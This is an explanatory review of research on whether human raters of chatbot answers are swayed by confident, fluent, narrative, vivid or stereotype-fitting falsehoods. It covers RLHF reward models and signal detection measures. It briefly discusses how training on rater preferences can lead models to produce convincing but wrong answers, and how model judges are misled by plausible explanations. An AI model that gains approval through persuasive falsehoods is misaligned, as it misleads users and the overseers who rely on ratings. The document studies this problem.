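# Whether human raters are swayed by persuasive falsehoods in evaluations of language models

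## How people rate model outputs, and what it means to be swayed

A language model is a program that developers train on large quantities of text to produce new text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models. No machine can check in general whether an answer to an open question is good, so the companies and researchers who build these models ask people. These people, called raters, judge a model's outputs for evaluation or training. Their judgements decide which model counts as better and influence later models.

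Models also make false statements, some of which are vivid, confident or consistent with what the reader already assumes. People may rate such a persuasive falsehood more highly than the same mistake in plainer words. If they do, rankings favour models that produce these falsehoods, and training may reproduce them. To find out whether this happens, we need to be clear about what raters do and what would count as their being swayed.

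### Who rates, and in what format

Contractors do much of the work. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used internal documents to describe how hundreds of them review real ChatGPT conversations. Each contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT answers. The scale runs from 1 to 7, according to a Vietnamese account of the same reporting, Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*. The instruction guide asks for accurate help and a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style, so a single rating reflects both accuracy and style.

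Other raters are specialists. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, profiled an emergency physician who grades medical answers for Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. Mercor's experts grade against a rubric they write with colleagues in their field. The company hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Working conditions vary. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, one contractor said that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she and her colleagues were not paid for assignments that ran over. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found contractors who had lost their jobs for letting a chatbot do the rating, and one who admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst on purpose. Academic studies mostly recruit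 from online panels instead and use attention checks to catch such raters.

The simplest format is an absolute score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a typical scale, on which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Pairwise choice is more common in training. The rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, and often by how much, on a scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some developers use an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces the rater to choose. An absolute score or pairwise choice about overall quality is a preference rating.

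Researchers sometimes collect both scores and pairwise preferences. For *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored 100 responses from 1 to 5 on five qualities of writing, and a separate exercise collected preferences on 30 pairs. The raters did not know which model had written what, which prevented a model's reputation from influencing them, but its style still could.

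A rater can also give a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether an output is correct or acceptable. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), raters struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, and the researchers settled on a binary scale for reasonableness. In error marking, raters give a yes-or-no verdict on each fault in a list. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had crowdworkers answer yes or no to ten questions about each output, including whether it was factually incorrect, contradicted itself or refused a reasonable request. A different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they liked.

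Comparing the two groups shows that an overall score has little to do with truth. When Hosking and colleagues fitted a regression of the quality scores on the marked errors, refusals lowered the scores most, and factual errors had much less weight. Error marking has problems too. The same researchers included answers that the model had written to a different prompt. Raters marked these answers down for factual errors, even though being irrelevant didn't make their facts any worse and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. A bad impression of one quality seems to affect how raters judge others, and presumably a good impression can too. Raters may also disagree about what they see. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), evaluators differed widely in how many errors they marked in the same translations.

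### What the ratings are for

Developers and researchers use ratings to compare models. On Arena, a public website, visitors see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one or declare a tie. The site combines many votes to rank the models.

Developers also use this kind of choice to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts what raters would prefer. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model scores answers in place of the raters, who could never read everything the process generates.

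A standard form of reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, assigns each answer a number *r* and puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training fits the reward model's scores to the raters' choices, so truth affects the scores only through the raters. If they pick confident wrong answers over hesitant right ones, the reward model will score confident wrong answers highly. Even a careful rater may choose a false answer because, as Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may be wrong. Researchers disagree about how much RLHF in practice makes models more convincing without making them more correct.

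### Judging correct, finding persuasive, coming to believe

Studies of persuasive text measure at least three different things, which are easily confused. Suppose a model writes an essay claiming that people use only a tenth of their brains. A rater who knows better can mark the claim as incorrect and still give the essay the highest score for persuasiveness without making a mistake, because that score is an opinion about the text, like a debating judge's opinion of a speech. A high persuasiveness rating for a false essay therefore does not show that the essay fooled anybody.

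Another reader starts out 10% sure that the claim is true and ends 40% sure. His belief has moved in the wrong direction, but his verdict will still be "incorrect", so a study that collects only verdicts would miss this change. To measure it, researchers ask readers how likely the claim is to be true before and after reading, preferably with a control group that reads something else, since people's answers drift when they are asked twice.

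A correctness judgement is the verdict a rater gives, and it can be wrong without reflecting any belief. The contractor who chose at random accepted many bad answers without being persuaded by them. Ranking and training models depends on the rater's verdict or preference, whatever the rater privately thinks, while belief change matters more for the effect of chatbots on the public. Evidence about verdicts can suggest something about beliefs, and the reverse, but each needs to be measured directly.

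### Why a gold label is necessary

When raters score confident answers higher than cautious ones, the confident wording may have misled them, or the confident answers may have deserved the scores because they were clearer or more often correct. Distinguishing these explanations requires more than the scores. It requires gold labels, the best available verdicts on whether each output is correct, obtained independently of the rater being tested. With gold labels, one can compute the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct.

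Hosking and colleagues varied tone by telling models to answer either assertively or cautiously. Because this instruction might also change how many errors the models made, they checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Compared with those labels, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. People who supply gold labels have usually read the same text in the same tone as the raters, so the tone may sway them too. This problem disappears when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, but most of what people ask chatbots can't be checked that way.

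A study with gold labels can find that raters accept 40% of wrong answers, but the cause may be ignorance, haste or boredom. To show that presentation swayed them, the study also has to compare their false positive rate for falsehoods in the persuasive style with their rate for equivalent falsehoods in a plainer style.

### Sensitivity and acceptance threshold

Even a rise in the false positive rate can mean different things. Psychologists who study false news separate them with signal detection theory, a framework that began in research on the senses. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, set out the four possible cases. Accepting a true statement is a hit, and rejecting one is a miss. Accepting a false statement is a false alarm, and rejecting one is a correct rejection. The false alarm rate is thus the false positive rate under another name. From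 the two rates of acceptance come two measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the rater tells true from false, and is zero for someone who guesses. The acceptance threshold, c, is zero when the rater leans neither way, positive when the rater leans towards "false", and negative when the rater leans towards "true" (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026, *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*).

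The formulas assume that each output leaves the rater with an impression of how true it seems. Impressions of true outputs follow a bell curve centred on T, and those of false outputs follow one centred on a lower value, F. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The rater says "correct" whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off k, so z(hit rate) equals T − k and z(false alarm rate) equals F − k. Subtracting the second from the first cancels k and gives d′ = T − F, the distance between the centres of the curves. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives c = k − (T + F)/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between T and F.

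Two studies by Hubeny and colleagues show why both measures are needed. In the first, 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged 80 political headlines and accepted 46% of the true ones and 28% of the false. In the second, 222 people in the United States and Britain judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines and accepted 66% of the true ones and 24% of the false. The two groups had similar false positive rates, but sensitivity, calculated from the average rates, was about 0.48 for the political headlines and 1.12 for the vaccine statements. The first group kept its false positives down largely by rejecting most headlines, including true ones.

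In a hypothetical example closer to model outputs, raters judge a set of plain answers, some true and some false, and then judge confident rewrites that make the same claims.

| Invented figures | Plain answers | Confident rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted (hits) | 70% | 80% |
| False answers accepted (false alarms) | 30% | 45% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 1.05 | about 0.97 |
| Acceptance threshold, c | 0 | about −0.36 |
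| Verdicts correct, if half the answers are true | 70% | 67.5% |
| Verdicts correct, if nine in ten are true | 70% | 77.5% |

The raters distinguish true answers from false ones almost as well as before, but they accept more of both. They now accept 45 of every 100 falsehoods, up from 30. They have been swayed by any reasonable definition, yet a study that reported only sensitivity would barely show it. The last row shows a worse problem. When most answers are true, accepting more answers makes the raters look more accurate, because the extra hits outnumber the extra false alarms.

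In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models that judge answers became more likely to accept them when a plausible explanation was attached, with no clear average change in how well they told right from wrong. One judge's accuracy rose by 1.7 to 6.7 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points. These results are for models and don't establish whether people respond the same way.

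A fall in c could mean that confident wording lowered the rater's cut-off, or that it made every answer, true or false, seem truer by the same amount. Yes-or-no verdicts cannot distinguish the two, because c depends only on where the cut-off lies relative to the curves, but pairwise choices might. In the invented example, if confident wording makes answers seem truer, a rater choosing between a plain truth and a confident falsehood will pick the truth about 68% of the time, compared with 77% when both are plain. If it only lowers the cut-off, the figure should stay near 77%, because choosing between two answers involves no cut-off. For the same reason, pairwise data cannot show where a rater's cut-off lies. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), where people had to choose between the AI's answer and the human's, c measured a tendency to pick the answer in a particular position.

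The threshold can also differ from claim to claim. Myside bias is the tendency to accept claims that suit one's own side more readily, whether or not they are true. Hubeny and colleagues measure it as the gap between a person's c for uncongenial headlines and for congenial ones. In their political study it averaged 0.66, larger than the average sensitivity of 0.52. Other work also finds that the effect falls mainly on the threshold. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* reports that when people judged politicians' statements, political agreement raised overall belief about eight times as much as it improved discernment. Across the 31 studies combined in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, people were more ready to call news true when it matched their ideology, and also when they felt they had seen it before. A model whose answers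 share a rater's assumptions could benefit from this without being especially eloquent.

Presentation can also make people more sceptical. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of news judgements, found that people were more sceptical of headlines with an image than of text alone. Other influences affect how well people tell true from false. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, hurried readers judged 69.6% of headlines correctly, against 72.7% for readers with more time, but were no more or less inclined to say "true". Contractors with shrinking time limits may be affected similarly, and telling them to be more suspicious would not give them more time to check.

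Making people suspicious is easier than making them discerning. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed the experiments on Bad News, a game meant to train people to spot misinformation. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, they found that in all but two cases players became more likely to call news false but no better at telling true news from false.

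## Why false text can seem true: findings from psychology

Psychologists spent decades studying what makes a statement seem true before companies began paying people to rate chatbots. They have proposed that readers find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, when the speaker sounds confident, or when it comes with a story, a technical-sounding explanation or vivid detail. The evidence is uneven. Repetition has a small but dependable effect, while the effect of vividness has been hard to demonstrate, even though it sounds the most obvious.

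### Repetition and ease of reading

People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *That’s just like, your opinion, man* describes an early demonstration by Hasher and colleagues. Participants rated the validity of true and false statements, including the false claim that only technically advanced societies have divorce. Two and four weeks later, they rated a mix of old and new statements. They rated the old statements as more valid than the new ones, whether the statements were true or false.

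Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, ran a larger test as a Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the design before researchers collect data. They analysed the answers of 567 people who saw statements again immediately, a day later, a week later or a month later. On average, participants rated repeated statements 4.52 for truth and new ones 4.14, and the difference appeared at every interval.

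The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, say that people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together in everyday life. This misleads people when a statement is easy to read for another reason, such as because they have seen it before or because it is more legible. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* cites experiments in which an easier colour contrast was enough to make statements seem truer.

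According to a newer account, the referential theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, and the statement seems true when those links are coherent. A second statement that uses the same names but relates them inconsistently should therefore seem no truer for the repetition. The two accounts are compatible but have different implications for polished prose. If ease of reading is enough to make a statement seem true, good style should help any falsehood. If coherent links in memory are also needed, good style should help an unfamiliar falsehood less than one the reader has already seen.

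Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which is common when studies that find no effect go unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium. It was 0.41 for trivia and similar statements but only 0.17 for headlines. Repetition increased the perceived truth of true and false statements by about the same amount. In signal detection terms, repetition should therefore mainly lower the acceptance threshold and leave sensitivity roughly unchanged.

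Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* that repeating a claim increases belief in it even when it contradicts what people already know, and that the first few exposures matter most. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* lists reports of this effect beyond trivia, including for consumer testimonials, opinions and false news stories. The effect is less dependable for extremely implausible statements.

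The effect depends heavily on what readers are doing when they first meet a claim. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.42 when the first task was unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting a statement was. When readers judged truth from the start, the effect fell to 0.10, with a margin of error that included zero. The protection from judging truth early seems to wear off after about two days.

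Raters often read several answers to the same prompt, and those answers may share an error. Different wording may not help, since the effect of repetition was no smaller in the few experiments that repeated only the gist of a statement. A rater who checks each claim for truth, as in error marking, should be fairly safe from repetition within the task. A rater who scores overall quality may be less protected, because that task is more like judging how interesting the statements were, as some participants did. Neither way of rating can undo exposure from years ago, which is how most people pick up a popular misconception or a stereotype.

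### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Listeners often assume that a confident speaker knows more, a habit called the confidence heuristic. It is reasonable as long as people express more confidence when they know more.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, asked participants to compare two imaginary financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate estimates, while the other's were more extreme than the results justified. For example, if 70% of a group of stocks rose, an adviser who had given each a 70% chance would be well calibrated, and one who had given each a 90% chance would be overconfident, even though both expected the same stocks to rise. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think she was more knowledgeable.

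In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sah, Moore and MacCoun found that people gave confident advisers low credibility ratings when they could see that the advisers were inaccurate. But when information about accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in buying performance data about an adviser who seemed confident.

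The last result is especially worrying for rating work. Raters seldom learn afterwards whether the answer they approved was correct, so a confident model doesn't lose credibility with them when it is wrong, as a confident colleague would. If confidence also makes people less inclined to check, then letting raters look things up will help least with the answers that most need checking. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers, as we would expect if they relied on the heuristic. However, the advisers in these experiments expressed confidence through numbers and estimates, while a chatbot mostly does so through tone.

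### Errors absorbed from stories

A story describes particular events, linked by cause and effect, and has characters who pursue goals. Walsh, Vaida and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stories in Action* that readers are less likely to feel manipulated by a story than by an argument, and less likely to argue back.

Readers can also pick up false facts from stories. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, summarise an experiment by Fazio and colleagues. Participants first answered general-knowledge questions, such as which ocean is the largest. Two weeks later they read stories that contained plausible errors about the same facts, then answered the questions again. Some gave the wrong answer from the story to questions they had earlier answered correctly.

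Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested how long such changes last. They gave 81 people either a story containing true and false assertions about the real world or a control story. The false assertions changed beliefs immediately after reading, and the change was larger in a group tested two weeks later. People were less sure of their beliefs than usual immediately after reading, but after two weeks their certainty in the altered beliefs was back to normal, perhaps because they remembered the claims but had forgotten that they came from fiction. The experiment was too small to measure precisely how much the effect grows.

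These experiments show that people learn falsehoods from stories, but not that the story form was responsible. They compared readers' answers with their own earlier answers or with answers given after a different story, so a false sentence in an encyclopedia might have misled readers as much. To isolate the effect of the form, researchers have to present the same case with and without a narrative. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) re-analysed 34 such comparisons and found that narratives were more persuasive by an average of about 0.13 standard deviations (a correlation of 0.067).

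Their prediction interval, the range in which the result of another similar study would plausibly fall, ran from about −0.22 to 0.49, so a new experiment could easily find that the narrative persuades less. Part of the variation may come from the subject. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, combined 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuaded more than statistics when readers were emotionally engaged, for example by a threat to their own health, and less when they were not. On that evidence, an invented story of a patient's recovery is more likely to make a rater accept a false medical answer than an anecdote is to make a rater accept a wrong answer about tax law.

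### Explanations that impress without explaining

Some text persuades by looking like an explanation. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside what they know when they imagine another person's point of view. The bad explanation was circular, saying only that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Each explanation also had a version with a remark about brain scans and the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the logic.

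Adults with no training in the subject found the explanations with neuroscience more satisfying, and the bad explanations gained much more than the good ones. Students taking a cognitive neuroscience course were also swayed. Experts were not, and they even marked down good explanations that included irrelevant neuroscience. Because the neuroscience helped bad explanations most, it made non-experts less sensitive to the difference between good and bad explanations.

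Pictures of brains had seemed to make articles more convincing, but *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reported little or no effect after many repetitions of that experiment. The effect of neuroscience language has held up better, and a similar one appears in other sciences. In *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found that people preferred explanations that brought in a more fundamental discipline, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology, even when it was irrelevant. Readers seem to favor any sign of a deeper mechanism, and a chatbot can supply one for almost any answer, right or wrong.

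Weisberg and colleagues asked participants how satisfying the explanations were, not whether they were correct, so some may have liked the neuroscience while recognizing that it proved nothing.

### Whether vivid detail persuades

In 1980 the psychologists Nisbett and Ross argued that vivid information influences people's inferences more than pallid, abstract information. They called information vivid if it was emotionally interesting, concrete and likely to provoke mental images, and close to the reader in time, space or the senses. They expected such information to attract attention and be easier to recall. Some well-known results fitted this argument, including an experiment, recounted by Walsh and colleagues, in which brief personal stories about university courses influenced students' choices much more than average course evaluation scores did.

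This definition of vividness is problematic because emotional interest and imagery are effects on a reader rather than features of a text. *The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness* discusses this criticism. If a passage counts as vivid only once it has stirred a reader, the claim that vivid passages stir readers is nearly circular.

Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and judged the vividness effect "weak if existent at all". In 1988 Collins and colleagues reported two experiments that may explain why people still believe in it. Participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but those messages changed attitudes no more than plain ones did. Readers seem to believe that vividness persuades, and to apply that belief when asked how persuasive a text is.

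Blondé and Girandola (2016) later published the most favourable summary, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*. They combined 43 experiments and found that vividness moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. They call this strongly reliable, which seems too generous because the figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22 without outliers. They also left out studies that reported a non-significant result without the means and standard deviations needed to calculate an effect, which tends to raise the average. When O'Keefe and Hoeken re-analysed the attitude data, the prediction interval ran from about −0.34 to 0.98. Vividness probably helps a little on average, but nobody could safely predict that it will help in a particular case.

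Some of this variation comes from whether the vivid detail supports the message's point. Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, gave 45 students health messages in three versions. The plain version said that alcohol slows reactions and makes accidents more likely. One vivid version described "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", which supports the point. The other said that reactions slow to a snail's pace, an image that has little to do with danger. Students who read the first vivid version remembered about 6.5 of the arguments, compared with 4.2 for the other two groups.

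Their second experiment is more relevant to judging answers because it varied the quality of the arguments. In it, 288 students read a message saying that airlines should not publicise every terrorist threat. Some versions gave strong arguments and others gave weak ones, such as the danger that panicking passengers would be sick on the carpet. The vivid details either suited the conclusion, such as a spotty prankster making the threatening calls, or worked against it, such as "foaming martyrs" whom any passenger would want to hear about.

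| Average agreement with the message, from 1 to 9 | Plain | Vivid detail that fits | Vivid detail that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 5.75 | 6.49 | 5.27 |
| Weak arguments | 3.67 | 3.90 | 4.08 |
| Difference | 2.08 | 2.59 | 1.19 |

The bottom row shows how well readers told good arguments from bad. They did this better with fitting detail than with ill-fitting detail. But the differences from the plain version were reliable only among students who scored low on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thought. Those who scored high distinguished the arguments well in every version. Similarly, Frey and Eagly had found in 1993 that vivid messages persuaded less than plain ones when listeners could attend to whatever they liked, but not when the experimenters told them to concentrate.

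According to Smith and Shaffer's explanation, vivid detail that illustrates an argument can lead a casual reader to think about the argument, which helps a good argument and exposes a bad one. Detail unrelated to the argument distracts the reader from it. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1984) found that the effect of vividness depends on whether the information it brings to mind is favourable. For example, an advertisement that vividly reminds people of a product's faults will sell less of it. Blondé and Girandola's data fit this explanation better than they fit Smith and Shaffer's. Vividness changed attitudes more when the topic was positive and when people remembered more of the message, although only eight studies had measured memory. Whether the detail fitted the argument made no detectable difference.

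Vivid detail does not always make a wrong answer more persuasive, and a detail that illustrates the error may help a rater notice it. The greater risk is striking detail that is accurate but unrelated to the mistake.

### From readers to raters

Many participants in these experiments were students earning course credit. Most were not asked to look for errors, offered pay for accuracy or given a source to check. A professional rater may have a rubric, relevant training and a browser, so we can't assume the effects would be the same size for raters. The experiments do show which features of a text can influence judgement, and therefore which ones a rating study should vary.

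Some of the differences matter less than they appear to. Ye and colleagues report that the illusory truth effect persists even when people are paid for accuracy, so paying raters for accuracy may not be enough to prevent it. Getting people to focus on truth seems to help more, at least against repetition, but it doesn't remove every bias. Abendroth and Richter asked participants to judge the validity of 56 claims about contested scientific topics, including the false claim that German biomass could already meet all of Germany's demand for fuel. People made more mistakes on false claims that fit their existing beliefs, and the pattern reappeared in a later experiment with 226 people that took their prior knowledge into account.

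Another of their experiments suggests why. Readers check what they read against what they know and believe, even when their task has nothing to do with truth, and a conflict slows them down. False claims that contradicted participants' beliefs slowed them, but false claims that agreed with their beliefs did not slow them measurably more than true claims did. A rater who relies on noticing that something seems off will therefore get no signal from an error that fits what he already thinks.

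Expertise protected Weisberg's neuroscientists from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience, but knowing the right answer did not reliably protect people from the effects of repetition or of errors in stories. The neuroscientists were judging explanations in their own field and presumably applied what they knew. Fazio's readers were following a plot and had little reason to use their knowledge. Hiring raters who know the subject may therefore not be enough if the task lets them read without applying what they know. None of these experiments gave readers a search engine and enough time to use it, so they do not show how much of the effect would remain after ordinary fact-checking.

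## Whether stereotype-conforming text is rated as more persuasive

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether raters find stereotype-conforming text more persuasive. A direct test would ask raters to judge the persuasiveness of each text in pairs of model-written texts that differ only in whether the people in them behave as a stereotype predicts. Stereotype-conforming text may well have some advantage, because it agrees with what many readers already assume. But the evidence for this comes from studies of other things, such as memory and judgements of probability, and some results suggest the opposite.

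### The closest experiments

Researchers have mostly studied counter-stereotypes, which are replies meant to challenge a stereotype. In *Challenging Negative Gender Stereotypes*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and colleagues (2024) showed 75 Americans statements such as "Women are bad at science" and "Men lack empathy for others", each with a reply written by ChatGPT. Participants said whether the reply could offend someone, whether anyone would dismiss it as untrue, and how effectively it could challenge stereotypes on social media. Replies that cited contrary facts, or pointed out that anyone can have the trait, did best overall. On average, 36% of the people who rated a reply thought it might offend. Participants didn't rate the stereotypes themselves, so the results don't show whether the stereotype or the reply was more persuasive. They also predicted other people's reactions, which may differ from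 their own.

*Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* (2023) has a similar limitation. Raters said how strongly they believed a stereotype, then ranked statements by how convincing they were, but all of the statements opposed the stereotype.

Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, tested whether counter-stereotypes change the people who read them. Their 1,247 participants each read ten short social-media exchanges. The control group read only about neutral subjects such as hiking. For the other participants, five of the exchanges began with a stereotype about women, followed by either a noncommittal reply or a counter-stereotype. Participants rated the counter-stereotypes' effectiveness at about 64 out of 100, but the groups did not differ reliably in how much they agreed with sexist statements or in how strongly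 they associated women with family and men with careers in a timed sorting task.

In this experiment, participants who agreed more with sexist statements rated the counter-stereotypes as less effective (r = −0.28, accounting for about 8% of the variation in ratings). A rater who holds a stereotype may therefore underrate text that contradicts it. However, the researchers did not check whether the facts cited in the replies were true, so some of the low ratings may have been deserved.

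The group that read stereotypes with noncommittal replies agreed with sexist statements slightly less than the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant, but Kiritchenko and colleagues suggest that blatant stereotypes may seem unfair to readers and make them suppress their own bias. If so, a chatbot would persuade few raters by stating outright that women can't drive, but raters would be less likely to notice the stereotype if an otherwise sensible answer merely assumed it.

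### Why a statement that fits a type can seem probable

The best-known reason to expect raters to find stereotype-conforming text more persuasive is a 1983 experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

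That answer breaks a rule of probability, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, if a teller) ≤ P(teller)

If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and a 95% chance that she is a feminist if she is a bank teller, the chance that she is both is 4.75%. Psychologists call the mistake of judging "both" more likely than "bank teller" alone the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman explained it by representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a type. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the statement fit her better even though it makes it less likely to be true.

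Critics reply that the students may have understood the question differently than the researchers intended. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that "probable" in everyday English can also mean plausible or well supported by evidence. Someone who has just read a paragraph about Linda's politics may reasonably assume the question is about which statement fits it. When researchers ask how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people make the mistake. But the wording probably doesn't explain all of the mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman also asked students which statement they would rather bet on, and 56% still chose the feminist bank teller.

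The same ambiguity affects rating forms that ask how "convincing" an answer is. The Linda problem also suggests how a model could benefit from inventing details. If a chatbot makes up a biography of an obscure librarian, adding that she is quiet and owns several cats could make the biography more believable, although each added detail could also be false. But the Linda problem compares a short statement with a longer one about the same person, not two equally long texts, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it.

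In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, readers rated an author's credibility at 4.67 on average when the text agreed with their beliefs and 3.14 when it disagreed. Easy wording raised the rating only when the text agreed with their beliefs. If stereotypes work the same way, a chatbot's fluent prose will make a falsehood more persuasive when it fits a stereotype and have little effect when it contradicts one. But people can know a stereotype without believing it, so the effect may be weaker for stereotypes than for personal beliefs.

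In the first experiment of *Open-Minded Midwifes, Literate Butchers, and Greedy Hooligans*, participants evaluated people whose descriptions either matched the stereotype of their group or clashed with it, such as a brutal midwife. People who fit the stereotype were not generally rated more favorably, and the ratings depended on how many good qualities the description contained. However, participants were judging the people described, and a reader can dislike a brutal midwife but still find her believable.

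### Retelling and repetition

Stereotypes also survive well when people retell stories. In 2000 the psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima passed a story about a man and a woman through chains of five people, each of whom read the previous version and wrote it down from memory. Early in the chains, people reproduced details that contradicted gender stereotypes better than details that fitted them, but by the end the stereotypical details had survived better. Later experiments by Lyons and Kashima suggest that this happens partly because people tell their listeners what they think those listeners already accept.

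Language models seem to have a similar tendency. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) cites an experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in which chains of retellings by language models showed human-like biases, including one towards gender stereotypes. Text that models have summarised several times may therefore become more stereotypical, but this is little evidence of how persuasive raters find it. A rater who reads an answer once is like the first person in Kashima's chains, who remembered the surprising details better.

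Repetition generally makes statements seem truer, and *True and Moral by Repetition* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) found that this includes flattering stereotypes such as "Italians are family-oriented". In the first experiment, 60 Americans saw 20 such statements for two seconds each, then rated those and 20 new ones from 1 (completely false) to 6 (completely true). The repeated statements averaged 4.14 and the new ones 3.93. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the statements were stereotypes, but participants still rated the repeated ones as truer, at 65.6 out of 100 against 63.2. A separate group of participants judged how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to a new member of the stereotyped group, and rated this as slightly less wrong for the repeated stereotypes.

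These are small effects on beliefs that participants had probably seen or heard many times before. The experiments included no statements that contradicted stereotypes, so they can't show that stereotypes gain more from repetition than other claims do. The new statements already averaged above the middle of the scale, which suggests that participants were inclined to accept them, but we would need ratings of matched counter-stereotypes to know whether that was unusual.

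### Stereotypes in raters and reward models

Some raters use stereotypes when they have little other information. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) took facts such as occupation, marital status and tobacco use from French patient records and removed the grammatical clues to gender. Nine young people at a French university then guessed the gender of 100 patients on a scale from 1 (female) through 4 (uncertain) to 7 (male). Five of them relied on stereotypes, such as guessing that manual workers were men and homemakers were women. The other four mostly stayed neutral. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and nine people are too few to establish how common either response is.

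Their bias score measures how far the guesses lie from 4, whatever the patient's actual gender. If most of the homemakers in the records were women, guessing "female" was sensible but would still raise the score. The result therefore shows that some raters rely on group membership, but not that this made their judgements worse.

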